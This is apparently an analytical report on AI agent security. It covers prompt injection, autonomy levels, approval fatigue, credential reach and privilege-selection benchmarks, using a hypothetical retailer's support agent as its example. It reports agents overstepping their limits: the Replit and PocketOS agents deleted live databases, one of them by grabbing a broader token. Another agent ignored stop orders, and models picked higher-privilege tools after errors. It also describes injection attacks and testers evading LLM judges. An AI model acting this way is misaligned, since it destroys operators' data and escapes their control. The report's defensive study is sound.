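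Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, called the rule a good starting point but "not enough". It objected that when an agent has properties A and B and asks a person before it acts, the burden moves to the user, which Evoke says "we know fails". Evoke recommends modelling the threats to each workflow instead, starting with an inventory of what the agent touches. This takes more work than counting an agent's properties, and Evoke has a commercial interest in it, but the worry about approvals is reasonable.

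A more basic problem with Meta's diagram, as Conffab describes it, is that it labels every pair of properties "Safe". Two properties may well be safer than three, but an agent with only two can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads public comments about the retailer and posts answers from the company's public social media account has A and C, but no access to anything private. A hostile comment could make it announce a false product recall, and the retailer would spend the next week denying it.

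The pair B and C has a similar gap. An agent that reads nothing from outsiders is hard to attack by prompt injection, but it can still misunderstand its owner and delete the wrong records. Meta designed the rule to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection, so the gap is more a limit on coverage than an error, but anyone who uses the rule as a general safety test will miss accidents like this.

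Applying the rule "within a session" also creates a problem. Respan and Invicti report OWASP's warning that an injection can write itself into an agent's long-term memory and affect every later session that reads it. The support agent might save a note from a hostile email on Monday, then act on it on Tuesday in a session that contains no outside mail. Each session would satisfy the rule, so to apply it properly, the retailer would have to treat stored notes as untrustworthy input whenever an outsider could have influenced them.

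The rule suggests a better design for the support agent. One session could read the customer's email and fill in a form with an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. A separate session, which never sees the email, could look up the order and decide on the refund. A planted instruction to email out the customer database would not reach the second session, because the form has no field for it. False refund claims would still get through, because they too consist of an order number and a listed reason.

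### What OWASP's incident data add

OWASP's August 2026 list adds some data on real incidents to the reasoning and invented examples above. In earlier editions, OWASP ranked the risks by practitioners' votes alone. For this edition, ReversingLabs reports, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers that sorted the 6,639 with enough detail. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, the biggest climb among the top five.

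Votes and data both supported the move. In OWASP (2026), the project's announcement of the new edition, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity has a commercial interest because it sells protection for agents, but Invicti's review reaches the same conclusion. Respan's guide says the agreement is clearest on the disclosure of sensitive information, which ranks second. Neither account says the data lowered excessive agency's rank, so the disagreement matters little here.

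The incident counts need careful handling, as two other entries make clear:

| Risk | Practitioners' vote | Incident record | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Excessive agency | High | High | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 |

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to security teams working so hard against it that few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the same argument could defend the importance of any risk with few recorded incidents. Classification may also explain some of the low count. If an injection makes an agent leak a customer's records, a classifier could reasonably file the case under disclosure or excessive agency.

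Misinformation, meaning wrong output that a person or a system believes, has the opposite pattern. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) concludes from this that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The data cannot establish that, because they count incidents, not what each one cost. They support the weaker claim that agents and other language-model systems often fail without an attacker, which is half of the argument's starting point.

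The counts are also limited because vulnerability databases list flaws, including many that researchers reported before anybody exploited them. The figure of 7,714 therefore doesn't measure how often AI systems did damage. Excessive agency may also have risen partly because more agents are now in use. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces when the list began, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. The ranking is decent evidence that excessive agency is a common and growing problem, but it is little help in judging the worst harm a particular agent could do, which has to be worked out from that agent's permissions.

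OWASP's advice closely matches the argument about permissions. Invicti quotes the project leads telling developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails.

Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, disagrees with much of this. He told ReversingLabs that a system can repair itself only if it has enough agency, and that cutting its agency makes it less capable and less secure. He also argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on every run. He would rather focus on detecting failures fast and letting the system adapt.

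Maccherone has a point about approval, and a company that removes every useful permission from its agents will get little from them. But a permission limit works even if nobody foresees the agent's behaviour, because the receiving system enforces it regardless of the model's output. Fast detection also helps because it shortens t in the refund calculation, though it cannot retrieve data that have already leaked.

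### Two incidents with deployed agents

In individual cases, the damage can be traced to a particular permission. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database of a project he was building, although he had told it to make no more changes. No attacker was involved. The agent had permission to delete the database, and only an instruction in the prompt protected the live data. Lemkin restored the data, and Replit said it would separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data.

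The Rule of Two does not cover this accident. The agent could reach and change a sensitive system, and it needed no hostile input to do harm.

The other case is a data exposure. According to hackernoobtips (2026), a site that publishes security tutorials, Meta confirmed in March 2026 that one of its internal agents had posted a reply on an internal forum without human approval. The reply contained bad advice, which set off a chain of events that exposed sensitive company and user data for roughly two hours to employees who were not authorised to see it. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale.

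This incident arose from permission to post on a forum, which few assessors would have graded as severe. The agent apparently did not open up the data itself. Presumably somebody with wider access followed its advice. An agent's own permissions limit what it can do directly, but people who read its messages may act on them using their own permissions. The support agent's replies go to customers, who cannot alter the retailer's systems. If the retailer also let it write to the accounts department, an assessor would have to consider what a trusting clerk might do on its advice.

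## What autonomy adds to the risk

Suppose the retailer stops requiring an employee to approve each refund and lets the support agent pay refunds all night unsupervised, but changes nothing else. The payment system still accepts the same requests, so the largest possible refund hasn't changed. Two large companies appear to disagree about whether the agent is now riskier.

AWS treats more autonomy as more risk. It advises customers to start with its less autonomous classes of agent and to consider "how risks increase as you move further up the levels". Its overview page, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, says the class of agents that start their own work "brings the most risk". A post from NVIDIA's security researchers, *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, says rising autonomy levels "do not inherently represent increasing risk". NVIDIA attributes the danger mostly to the agent's tools.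 If none of those tools can do anything sensitive, an attacker who manipulates the agent can mainly spread misinformation, however freely the agent plans. In NVIDIA's view, autonomy makes it harder to work out where an attacker's text could end up.

AWS's ranking doesn't show whether autonomy itself adds risk, because its higher classes combine wider access with looser supervision. The top class could be the riskiest because of the access alone.

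### Counting the paths

NVIDIA sorts systems by the shape of their control flow, meaning which steps can follow which.

| NVIDIA level | Who sets the order of steps | Shape | Paths in a small example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody needs to: one request, one model call | A single step | 1 |
| 1 | The developer, in advance | A fixed chain | 1 |
| 2 | The model, but only at decision points the developer chose | Branches that never loop back | 8, for three yes-or-no branches |
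| 3 | The model, at every step, including when to stop | Loops | 9,765,625, for ten free choices among five tools |

The number of paths is the product of the number of options at each step. Three yes-or-no branches in a row give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and ten choices among five tools give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. If the model may also stop early, the shorter sequences bring the total to about 12.2 million. Each extra step multiplies the number of full-length paths by five. These figures count only the order of the tools, not what the model enters into them, such as which customer to look up.

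A tester can inspect eight paths in an afternoon, but inspecting 9.8 million at one per second would take 113 days. Most of those sequences make no sense as customer service, but the tester can't skip them for that reason, because a senseless sequence, such as ten refunds in a row, can still do harm.

The support agent is at level 3 because its model picks each call. It would stay there even if an employee approved every call, since NVIDIA bases its levels on who chooses the steps and treats approval as a control the developer adds afterwards. AWS counts approval as part of autonomy, so the two companies disagree partly because they define autonomy differently.

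### Following an attacker's text

The number of paths matters because of a defence called taint tracing. Software marks a run as tainted once untrusted data enters it, then either blocks sensitive tools for that run or requires a person to reauthorise them. Anything the model writes after reading tainted text is tainted too, because nobody can reliably tell which words influenced it. Lynch and Harang (2025) state the rule as "Once tainted, always untrusted" in *From Prompts to Pwns*, a conference talk from NVIDIA.

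At level 1 the designer can do the tracing on paper. For example, if a fixed chain reads a supplier's web page and then emails the sales figures to a manager, the designer can move the email to the front so that nothing on the page can affect it. At level 2 the designer lists the paths, finds those where outside text enters before a sensitive tool runs, and adds a filter or an approval there.

At level 3, any step's output can become the input to any later step, so tainted text may reach every tool. NVIDIA calls tracing it "almost intractable" in the general case, yet still recommends tracing for level 3 systems. Nobody can map every route beforehand, but software can still flag untrusted text when it arrives during a live run. The flag provides little information, though, because the support agent reads a stranger's email on its first turn. Every run is therefore tainted before the agent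 has done anything, and an employee would have to authorise every refund.

Finer tracing follows individual files instead of whole runs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the problem is visible only in the file's history. The paper's monitor treats each new file as derived from everything the agent read to make it. On prepared test cases, it detected 89.2% of violations. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of cases in which one agent carried out a harmful action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. This is a good result for tasks where someone has specified which data must not be sent out, but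 the method helps less with the support agent's refunds, where the false statement is in the customer's own claim.

Another option is to keep untrusted text away from the main agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a design by Kravchenko and colleagues that processes untrusted data in a disposable branch, passes back only a validated, structured result and discards the rest. The form between two sessions, suggested in the previous section for the support agent, works in much the same way.

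The retailer could also lower the agent's autonomy level. Ordinary code could read one email, have the model extract the complaint, look up the sender's order, let the model choose between refunding and declining, and send a reply. Each run could then follow only two paths, and neither includes issuing ten refunds in a row or accessing another customer's account. False claims would still succeed, but the redesign removes several kinds of harm without changing the account's permissions. This supports AWS's view more than one would expect from NVIDIA's slogan. Lynch and Harang themselves advise developers to "minimize autonomy wherever possible".

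### How long an error runs

Autonomy also affects how much damage an agent does before anyone notices. AWS warns of runaway processes and of compromised agents that operate for long periods undetected. The support agent's losses are easy to calculate:

loss = refunds per hour × amount of each refund × unattended hours

Suppose the agent starts granting every refund request one evening, because an attacker has found an email that works or because the model has misread a change in policy. At 50 refunds an hour of $200 each, the loss is $10,000 an hour, or $120,000 over twelve unattended hours. If the agent had the same permissions but an employee checked on it every hour, the loss would be about $10,000.

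With the $2,000 daily cap from the previous section, the payment system blocks the eleventh refund, twelve minutes into the fault, and the loss stays at $2,000 a day however long the employee is away. (A fault that runs past midnight, when the cap resets, could cost $4,000.) Once the agent reaches the cap, honest customers can't get refunds that day either, so the retailer would need to set it a little above the normal daily volume of refunds.

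With the cap in place, supervision hardly affects how much the retailer loses in one night. This is the strongest support in this example for NVIDIA's focus on tools. A cap on account lookups would help less, because the retailer cannot recover leaked addresses.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Those figures are already old. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) described leaving newer models to run for hours. It also reported that in one long internal session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of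 processors, but an automated check stopped it.

AWS recommends quotas and automated kill switches for runaway agents. A kill switch has to work from outside the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The retailer should be able to disable the agent's payment account rather than having to message the agent.

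### How closely people look before they approve

Companies usually respond to these problems by requiring a person to approve risky actions. NVIDIA suggests this for level 3 agents as a last resort, when the data can't be sanitised or traced. Approval can help only if the person looks at the request and can see the harm in it.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

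Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so people guarding their own systems may well do better than 13.6%. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

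Academic surveys also find that many people approve requests without careful review. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so the real rates of inattention are probably higher.

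Two other results from Wu and colleagues suggest that careful staff may not make up for a freer agent. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. Those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of the rest). Heavy users may hear of more incidents, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

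Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's February data, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That makes sense for code, which a programmer can test and revert. It suits the support agent less well, because interrupting the agent after it has sent an email doesn't undo the email.

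Anthropic also estimated that 73% of tool calls from its business customers' agents had a person involved in some way, and that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound because the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Being involved also requires much less of a person than reading the request.

### When approval works

People review a request more carefully when it is unusual or important. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they take more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain privileges.

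The information shown in an approval prompt also affects the risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. It attributes 80 of these to automatic approval and 31 to uninformative prompts, with some overlap. A request to run a setup script is one example of an uninformative prompt. The command is short and routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

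Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to give people better information. They showed 80 volunteers a mix of safe and unsafe requests, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
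| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain, since its statistical range includes zero. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than any real reviewer should expect, which probably kept the volunteers alert. Even with the best display, they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

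Requiring approval for everything is a poor plan. At 50 refunds an hour and 33 seconds per check, checking the support agent's refunds would take an employee 28 minutes of every hour, and the later checks would probably be worse than the early ones. If the retailer required approval only for refunds to a new card or to customers with several recent claims, there might be five to check an hour, and checking them carefully would take under three minutes.

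Rules that people write in advance could reduce the number of prompts, but only if the rules allow or block actions outright instead of referring them back to the user. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day in which an agent attempted eighteen actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. Participants who first wrote standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless (nearly everyone allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight), so the blocking rate understates how well people protected themselves from harm.

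A reviewer's confidence is also poor evidence of a good review. In the study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a programming agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure.

### Where AWS and NVIDIA are compatible

NVIDIA is right that an autonomy level cannot rank two agents with different tools. An agent that chooses its own steps but can't reach anything sensitive may be safer than one that follows a fixed sequence ending in a bank transfer. AWS is right that autonomy adds risk for many agents that already hold dangerous permissions, because more freedom gives an attacker's text more routes to those permissions and less supervision leaves errors uncaught for longer. NVIDIA's later *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, based on six months of attacks on real agents, makes nearly the same point. It calls fully autonomous systems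 "with enterprise credentials" inherently risky, which ties the risk to permissions as well as autonomy.

Removing a person does not always add risk, and AWS's position is wrong if it implies otherwise. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison can't establish the cause, because users chose their own mode and the sample contained only flagged sessions. But together with the planted-command experiment, it makes it plausible that replacing a tired reviewer with an automated check can lower risk while raising autonomy.

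NVIDIA's testers are wary of such checks when they rely on a language model. They routinely got past models acting as judges, sometimes just by claiming to be administrators. A check can work better than an inattentive employee and still fail against a persistent attacker. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases designed to defeat it, and the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

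Both companies therefore want firm controls outside the model. AWS describes a "security box" that every interaction with the outside world must pass through, and uses an agent's autonomy to decide how strict the box should be. This is a sensible use of autonomy levels and doesn't require them to measure risk. AWS adds that as autonomy rises, people shift from approving actions towards auditing them. Few developers seem to have made that change, since only 20% of those in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing what their agents do. The $2,000 cap would let the retailer review the support agent's refunds each morning, whereas without it the retailer could lose $10,000 even between hourly checks.

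## Why an agent can reach more than it was granted

In most companies, the support agent's own permissions don't limit the harm it can do, because other systems act on its behalf. Its tools may log in under accounts with wider permissions, and other programs may act on the messages it sends. An agent's effective reach is everything it can affect, directly or through accounts, tools and other agents.

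*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) separates permission, which covers what a program may do to things it can access directly, from authority, which also covers effects it can cause through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies, he can read the contents without anyone breaking a rule. Karp (2026), in a mailing-list post, gives a case closer to an agent's tools. If you may call a service that updates a database when you ask, you can update the database. Some papers on agents use "authority" for what a person has approved, so "effective reach" is the safer term here.

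### Drawing the map

Suppose the retailer never set up a payment login for the support agent, so the refund tool uses a finance account that the accounts department and a bookkeeping agent already share. The payment system receives the same credentials from all three, so it cannot apply the $200 limit to the support agent alone. A developer writes the limit into the refund tool's code instead.

An assessor works out the agent's effective reach by drawing every account, tool, data store and agent as a point. They then draw an arrow from X to Y wherever X can act through Y or Y trusts what X sends it.

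| From | To | Why there is an arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Lookup, refund and email tools | The harness runs the agent's calls |
| Lookup tool | Customer database | The tool has a login that can read it |
| Refund tool | Finance account | The tool logs in with it |
| Email tool | Bookkeeping agent | That agent acts on any email from a company address |
| Bookkeeping agent | Finance account | It logs in with the same credentials |
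| Finance account | Refunds of any size, supplier payments, suppliers' bank details | The payment system accepts all of these from the account |

The assessor starts at the support agent and follows the arrows in rounds. If S₀ contains only the agent, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ {Y : some X in Sₖ has an arrow to Y},

and the effective reach is the set at which this stops growing. The first round adds the three tools. The second adds the customer database, the finance account and the bookkeeping agent. The third adds large refunds, supplier payments and suppliers' bank details, and the fourth adds nothing. The support agent's list of tools mentions none of the things in the third round.

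This set is an upper bound, because following the arrows means assuming that every program along the way is hostile. Miller and Shapiro explain that such a bound can reliably rule access out but can't confirm it. If the map is complete and no chain of arrows leads to the payroll system, the support agent can't change anyone's salary. A chain does lead to supplier payments, so the agent might be able to reach them, and the assessor has to examine each path.

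One path runs through the refund tool, a short program that sends only refund requests of up to $200. A developer can read its code and, barring a bug, rule that path out. The other path runs through an email to the bookkeeping agent. The bookkeeping agent ignores outside mail, but a stranger could trick the support agent into sending it an internal request to change a supplier's bank details. A language model decides what happens next, and this path can't be ruled out because nobody can prove that the model will always refuse.

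The shared account also undermines the support agent's $2,000 daily cap on refunds. If the accounts department refunds up to $30,000 on a busy day, a cap on the shared account has to be at least $32,000 to cover both. On a quiet day, a malfunctioning support agent could refund nearly that much.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, map a bank's agents in a similar way, with arrows from each agent to those that depend on it. When one agent fails a safety check, their software blocks every agent downstream. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. They prove that the damage zone equals the set of downstream agents, but this follows from their blocking rule and isn't evidence of how often failures spread in practice. The map is still useful in an emergency because it shows which other agents to stop.

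### The confused deputy

The bookkeeping agent in this example is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its power by someone who lacks that power. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

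Hardy explains that the compiler had rights from two sources, the user and its own installation, and no way to specify which to use for each file. The code was correct when it was written but became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra right. Finding the fault would have meant checking every place where the compiler wrote a file. Agents get new permissions in much the same way, long after anyone last checked how they use the old ones.

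*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that accesses a resource for a user when the agent is allowed to access that resource but the user is not. For example, an agent with access to the personnel database is a confused deputy if it looks up everyone's salaries for an employee who cannot open the database.

The obvious remedy, making the agent act with the user's permissions, works well for salaries but not for refunds, because no customer has permission to issue one. The support agent exists to do things that customers cannot do themselves, so some system has to approve or deny each refund separately.

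Developers can't assume that their toolkit checks the details of each tool call. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. By default, all three control which tools a model can call, but none checks whether a particular amount or recipient is allowed. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker.

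Mellafe Zuvic then placed a program between the model and the payment tool that checks each recipient against a list the operator wrote in advance, and each amount against a limit. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised attempts by an AI attacker that received the reason for every refusal. An early version accepted an amount of "not a number", because the test for exceeding the limit returns false for that value. He tested his own product against mock payments, so the audit is the firmer result. Such a check would stop the support agent from sending money to a stranger's card, but not from paying a false claim to a customer's own card.

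Hardy's preferred solution was to give the compiler an open file instead of a file name. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that can both copy a file. "cp" receives two file names, so it needs access to any file the user might name. "cat", with its input and output redirected, receives two open files and needs no other access. OpenAI's tip to have the application supply the order number applies the same idea to a refund tool, which then gets access to one order instead of any order it could name.

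### Inherited and shared credentials

Many agents don't have their own accounts. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) describes agents that run with the full access of whoever created them. If someone with clearance to see health records builds an agent, a colleague's agent without clearance may be able to get those records by asking the first agent. An attacker who takes over the first agent gains access to everything its creator can open.

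A single inherited credential can give an agent far more access than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) examines a common type of access token for GitHub, a service that stores software code. An agent with this token gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. A programmer who gives an agent this token to fix a bug in one repository therefore exposes all the others too.

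PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, lost its live database this way in April 2026. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, a coding agent working in a test environment hit a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it with a different token. The token was meant for a limited purpose but had broad permissions at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. With one call, the agent deleted the storage volume that held both the database and its backups.

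Abdelwahab describes the incident on Railway's blog. The agent found the long-lived token on disk and sent its request to an older interface that deleted data immediately, although Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover recent data, but Railway later restored the database and extended the 48-hour delay to the older interface.

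The path runs from the agent to the disk, the token, Railway's interface, the live volume and the backups. An assessor who listed only the agent's tools would have missed it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns about this and counts file permissions, network routes, delegated tokens and services that can act for the agent as part of what it can affect. For PocketOS, an assessor would have needed to search the disk for tokens and check what Railway accepted from each one, because the token's intended purpose was a misleading guide to what it could do.

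The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own identity with its own keys. They also warn that keys are easier to steal when organisations leave them unchanged or share them between agents. If the support agent had its own payment login, the $200 limit and the $2,000 cap would apply to it again, and the payment records would show which refunds it made.

### Permissions that last too long

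Permissions that a system checks only at start-up are even harder to withdraw once agents delegate work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after the agent supervising them has stopped. If the support agent starts three helpers to clear a backlog and an employee then disables the support agent, the helpers may keep issuing refunds with credentials they already hold.

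The six agencies recommend interrupting agents mid-task when their permissions change. They also recommend that delegated permissions expire at a set time and that there be a record of who granted them. Until the retailer has such measures, its map needs an arrow for every credential that still works, including those the settings page lists as withdrawn.

### Trust between agents

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces a failure that involves two agents:

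1. A user asks the first agent to summarise invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message that contains a planted request for a payment.
3. It passes the request to a finance agent, without mentioning that the user's task was read-only.
4. The finance agent sends the payment request with a valid credential, and the payment goes through.

The payment system can verify the finance agent's login, but it receives no information about the email or the user's original request, so a stronger password would not help. The restriction has to be sent with the task in a form the payment system can check.

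Language models are poorly suited to catching this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so the second agent tends to accept the first agent's request as legitimate. An agent that lacks a permission may also be able to configure and launch another agent that has it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent cannot open sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time would probably consider such an agent harmless.

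*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a condition under which permissions do limit a chain of agents. Each agent may pass on only part of its own access, and all of them draw on one budget for potential damage, which can only shrink. If BRᵢ is the set of resources that the i-th agent in the chain can affect, then

BRᵢ ⊆ BRᵢ₋₁.

The next agent's access is part of the previous agent's, and its remaining budget is no larger, so it can't affect anything the previous agent couldn't. Under this rule, the support agent could give a helper access to one order and $60, and an attacker who controlled the helper would gain no more than that.

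This guarantee does not cover the retailer's bookkeeping agent, which already had wider access than the support agent and did not receive that access from it. The bookkeeping agent accepts requests from the support agent, and narrowing what the support agent delegates would not remove the arrow between them.

### What a shell adds

An agent with access to a command shell can reach almost everything on the machine, including saved tokens and the network. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that an agent that cannot delete a backup with its own permissions may still be able to obtain a credential that lets it do so.

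Cutting access everywhere has drawbacks too. The same work cites a company's account of a year of internal deployments, in which agents with very narrow permissions made decisions from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. It suggests giving an agent wide read access and a separate, narrower identity for making approved changes. This suits an agent that diagnoses a failed software release, but it is less suitable for the support agent, which reads data worth stealing.

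### Which tools agents choose

How often an agent uses its widest access depends partly on the model, so effective reach does not determine it. FORTIS, the benchmark described earlier, found that models tend to choose more powerful tools than they need. ToolPrivBench, published in June 2026, tested whether they still do this when something goes wrong.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 scenarios covering eight fields, including databases, healthcare and education. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Any of the six can complete the task alone, which two language models and then human reviewers checked. The first call to each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call succeeds. Higher-privilege tools always work the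 first time. The agent has five turns, and the benchmark counts a violation if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B had the highest rate at 64.9%. Three models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5) stayed below 10%. In one scenario, a user asked a small Qwen model to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, so the model used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, although it could have retried or used two other ordinary tools.

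Errors caused most of GPT-5.2's violations. It chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The PocketOS agent also switched to a more powerful credential when an ordinary one failed, although nobody had offered it that credential as a tool.

Yang and colleagues tested an ordinary safety training method, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, and it did not fix the problem. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but that model's use of excess privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This may be because enrolling a student is a harmless request whichever tool the agent uses. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of excess privilege from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss on general tests.

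### Labelling the tools

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried a simpler remedy in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also tested an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same privilege level after an error, alone and with the labels.

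Labels reduced violations by up to 19.3 percentage points, from 38.4% to 19.1% on Qwen3.5-397B. Labels of the same format that gave only a tool's response time did not reduce them on any model, so the information about privilege made the difference. The benchmark's count, however, leaves out an agent that tries all three ordinary tools once and then uses a powerful one, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. The results for the five largest models show how much this matters:

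| Model | Violations, no labels | Violations, labels | Any use of a powerful tool, no labels | Any use, labels | Any use, labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 62.9% | 71.3% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 87.3% | 76.5% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 16.0% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 3.3% |

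Kimi looks fairly careful by the benchmark's count, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. On most models, labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool. When Qwen3.5 had to publish an article without labels, it switched to a powerful tool after one error, and adding labels delayed the switch until after three errors. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, and the retry worked.

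Claude's low rates have a different drawback, which is that it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without labels or the instruction. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping and reporting is a good way to fail for a support agent with access to a finance account.

Both studies used simulated tools and scripted errors. Agents have unusually strong reasons to switch when ordinary tools always fail first and powerful ones never do, so these percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents use excess privilege. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with a violation rate of 56.6% when errors occurred. They ran this comparison on only three small models, and removing the errors had no effect on one of them, Llama-3.1-8B.

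On the same scenarios, Llama had a violation rate of 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second, so how researchers run a model can greatly change the result. The second study ran each condition only once, and its labels separated the two groups of tools perfectly, which a company's own labels may not do. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in both studies are also older than GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The results are good evidence that an error can push an agent towards more privilege, but only weak evidence of how often a current model would respond this way.

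### What remains of the ceiling

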